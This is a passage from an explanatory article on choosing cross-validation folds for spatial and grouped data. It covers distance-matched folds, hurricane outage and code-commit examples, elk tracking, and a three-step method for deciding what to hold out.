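and random folds are nearly right. If only 30 per cent is close, the error is about 75, and the clusters' figure of 77.5 is nearer.

### Folds that match the map

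Meyer and Pebesma (2022) conclude in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables* that the test should resemble the predictions needed to make the map. In a method from Milà and colleagues, the analyst measures how far each place on the map is from its nearest sample, then chooses what to leave out of training so that the distances between test and training points have the same distribution. The result is close to random folds when the samples are evenly spread and closer to blocks when they are clustered. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes an implementation in R.

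Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, repeated the Amazon experiment with four arrangements of samples, from randomly spread to entirely outside the mapped region. A version of the distance method gave reliable error estimates for the three arrangements with samples inside the region. Random folds did so only when the samples were randomly spread. When all the samples came from outside the region, even blocks and matched folds underestimated the error, because conditions in the region differed from anything in the data.

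This is good evidence for matching, but Linnenbrink and Meyer helped develop the methods they tested, and the experiment covers one variable in one region. Distance is also only a stand-in for difficulty. Two places 20 km apart with a mountain range between them can differ more than two places 200 km apart.

Researchers on both sides agree that the best test is a new random sample from the whole mapped area, with no need to hold out blocks. Wadoux and colleagues found that it gave unbiased estimates with little variation. Such a sample is often impractical to collect, and Meyer and Pebesma doubt that anyone will ever collect one for the whole globe. *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022), by the same group as the 2021 critique, addresses the harder case of clustered samples.

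A model can also map biomass accurately without having learned what drives it. Ploton and colleagues reanalysed a published world map of soil worms whose model had explained 86 per cent of the variance in random folds. A model using only coordinates explained 80 per cent. The map could still be useful near its samples, but its score is poor evidence that climate or soil explains where the worms live. To support that claim, an analyst should compare the model with one that uses only location, and test both on distant places.

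### How to choose the group

These cases suggest a method with three steps.

1. Name the next case the model will meet, as specifically as possible. "A new outage" is too vague. "One of our own counties in the first hurricane of next year" is specific enough.
2. List what that case will share with the training data, such as the place, the people, the project, the storm or the season.
3. Hold out the rest. If the next case will not share a group with the training data, no test case should share one either. If it will, that group can stay on both sides.

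| Next case | What it will share with the training data | What to hold out |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own county in the next storm | The county and its past storms | Whole storms, including all their days |
| A county with no outage records in the next storm | Only the general effect of weather | The state and the storm together |
| A line added next month to a known project | The project and often the file and author | All later commits |
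| A line in a new customer's project | Only the programming language | Whole projects |
| An unmeasured place on a map with evenly spread samples | Nearby samples | Random points |
| An unmeasured place on a map with clustered samples | Samples at various distances | Points or blocks at matching distances |

An ordinary grouped split isn't enough for the second row, because holding out a state leaves the same storm in training through other states, and holding out a storm leaves the state in training through other storms. The analyst has to test on one state in one storm and remove every training row that shares either. With 13 states and 28 dates of equal size, this leaves 12/13 × 27/28, or 89 per cent, of the rows for training, but it requires 364 model fits instead of 13 or 28. Essus and colleagues did not run this test, so their table has no score for a new state in a new storm.

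If an analyst isn't sure whether a group is large enough, she can try a larger one and see whether the score drops further. Roberts and colleagues modelled where 43 elk in Canada chose to spend their time. Random folds of single positions made the model look excellent, and holding out whole animals lowered its score. Holding out animals with separate home ranges did not lower it further, so the individual was a large enough group for predicting new elk in that area.

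Holding out a larger group is not always better, though. Gurov's score was lowest with whole projects held out, but a team working on its own project doesn't need that test and could reject a useful model by relying on it.

Some models will be used on several kinds of case. If 70 per cent of a tool's future lines will come from known projects and 30 per cent from new ones, the developer should test on each kind and report both scores. If she needs one number, she can weight the scores by these shares, provided the score is an average over single cases, such as accuracy or squared error. Concordance compares pairs of lines, so a weighted average would leave out pairs with one line from a known project and one from a new project.

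The outage data contain thousands of rows but only six hurricanes. Even with the best inputs for each hurricane, the average error ranged from 5 percentage points for Ian to 17 for Michael. A company should see the error for each hurricane as well as the overall average, since the next hurricane could resemble Ian or Michael.

Sometimes the data contain nothing like the next case. If every sample comes from one cluster, no split can test predictions as far from the training data as those needed for the rest of the map. Meyer and Pebesma recommend leaving those distant areas grey, because any error reported for them would be a guess.
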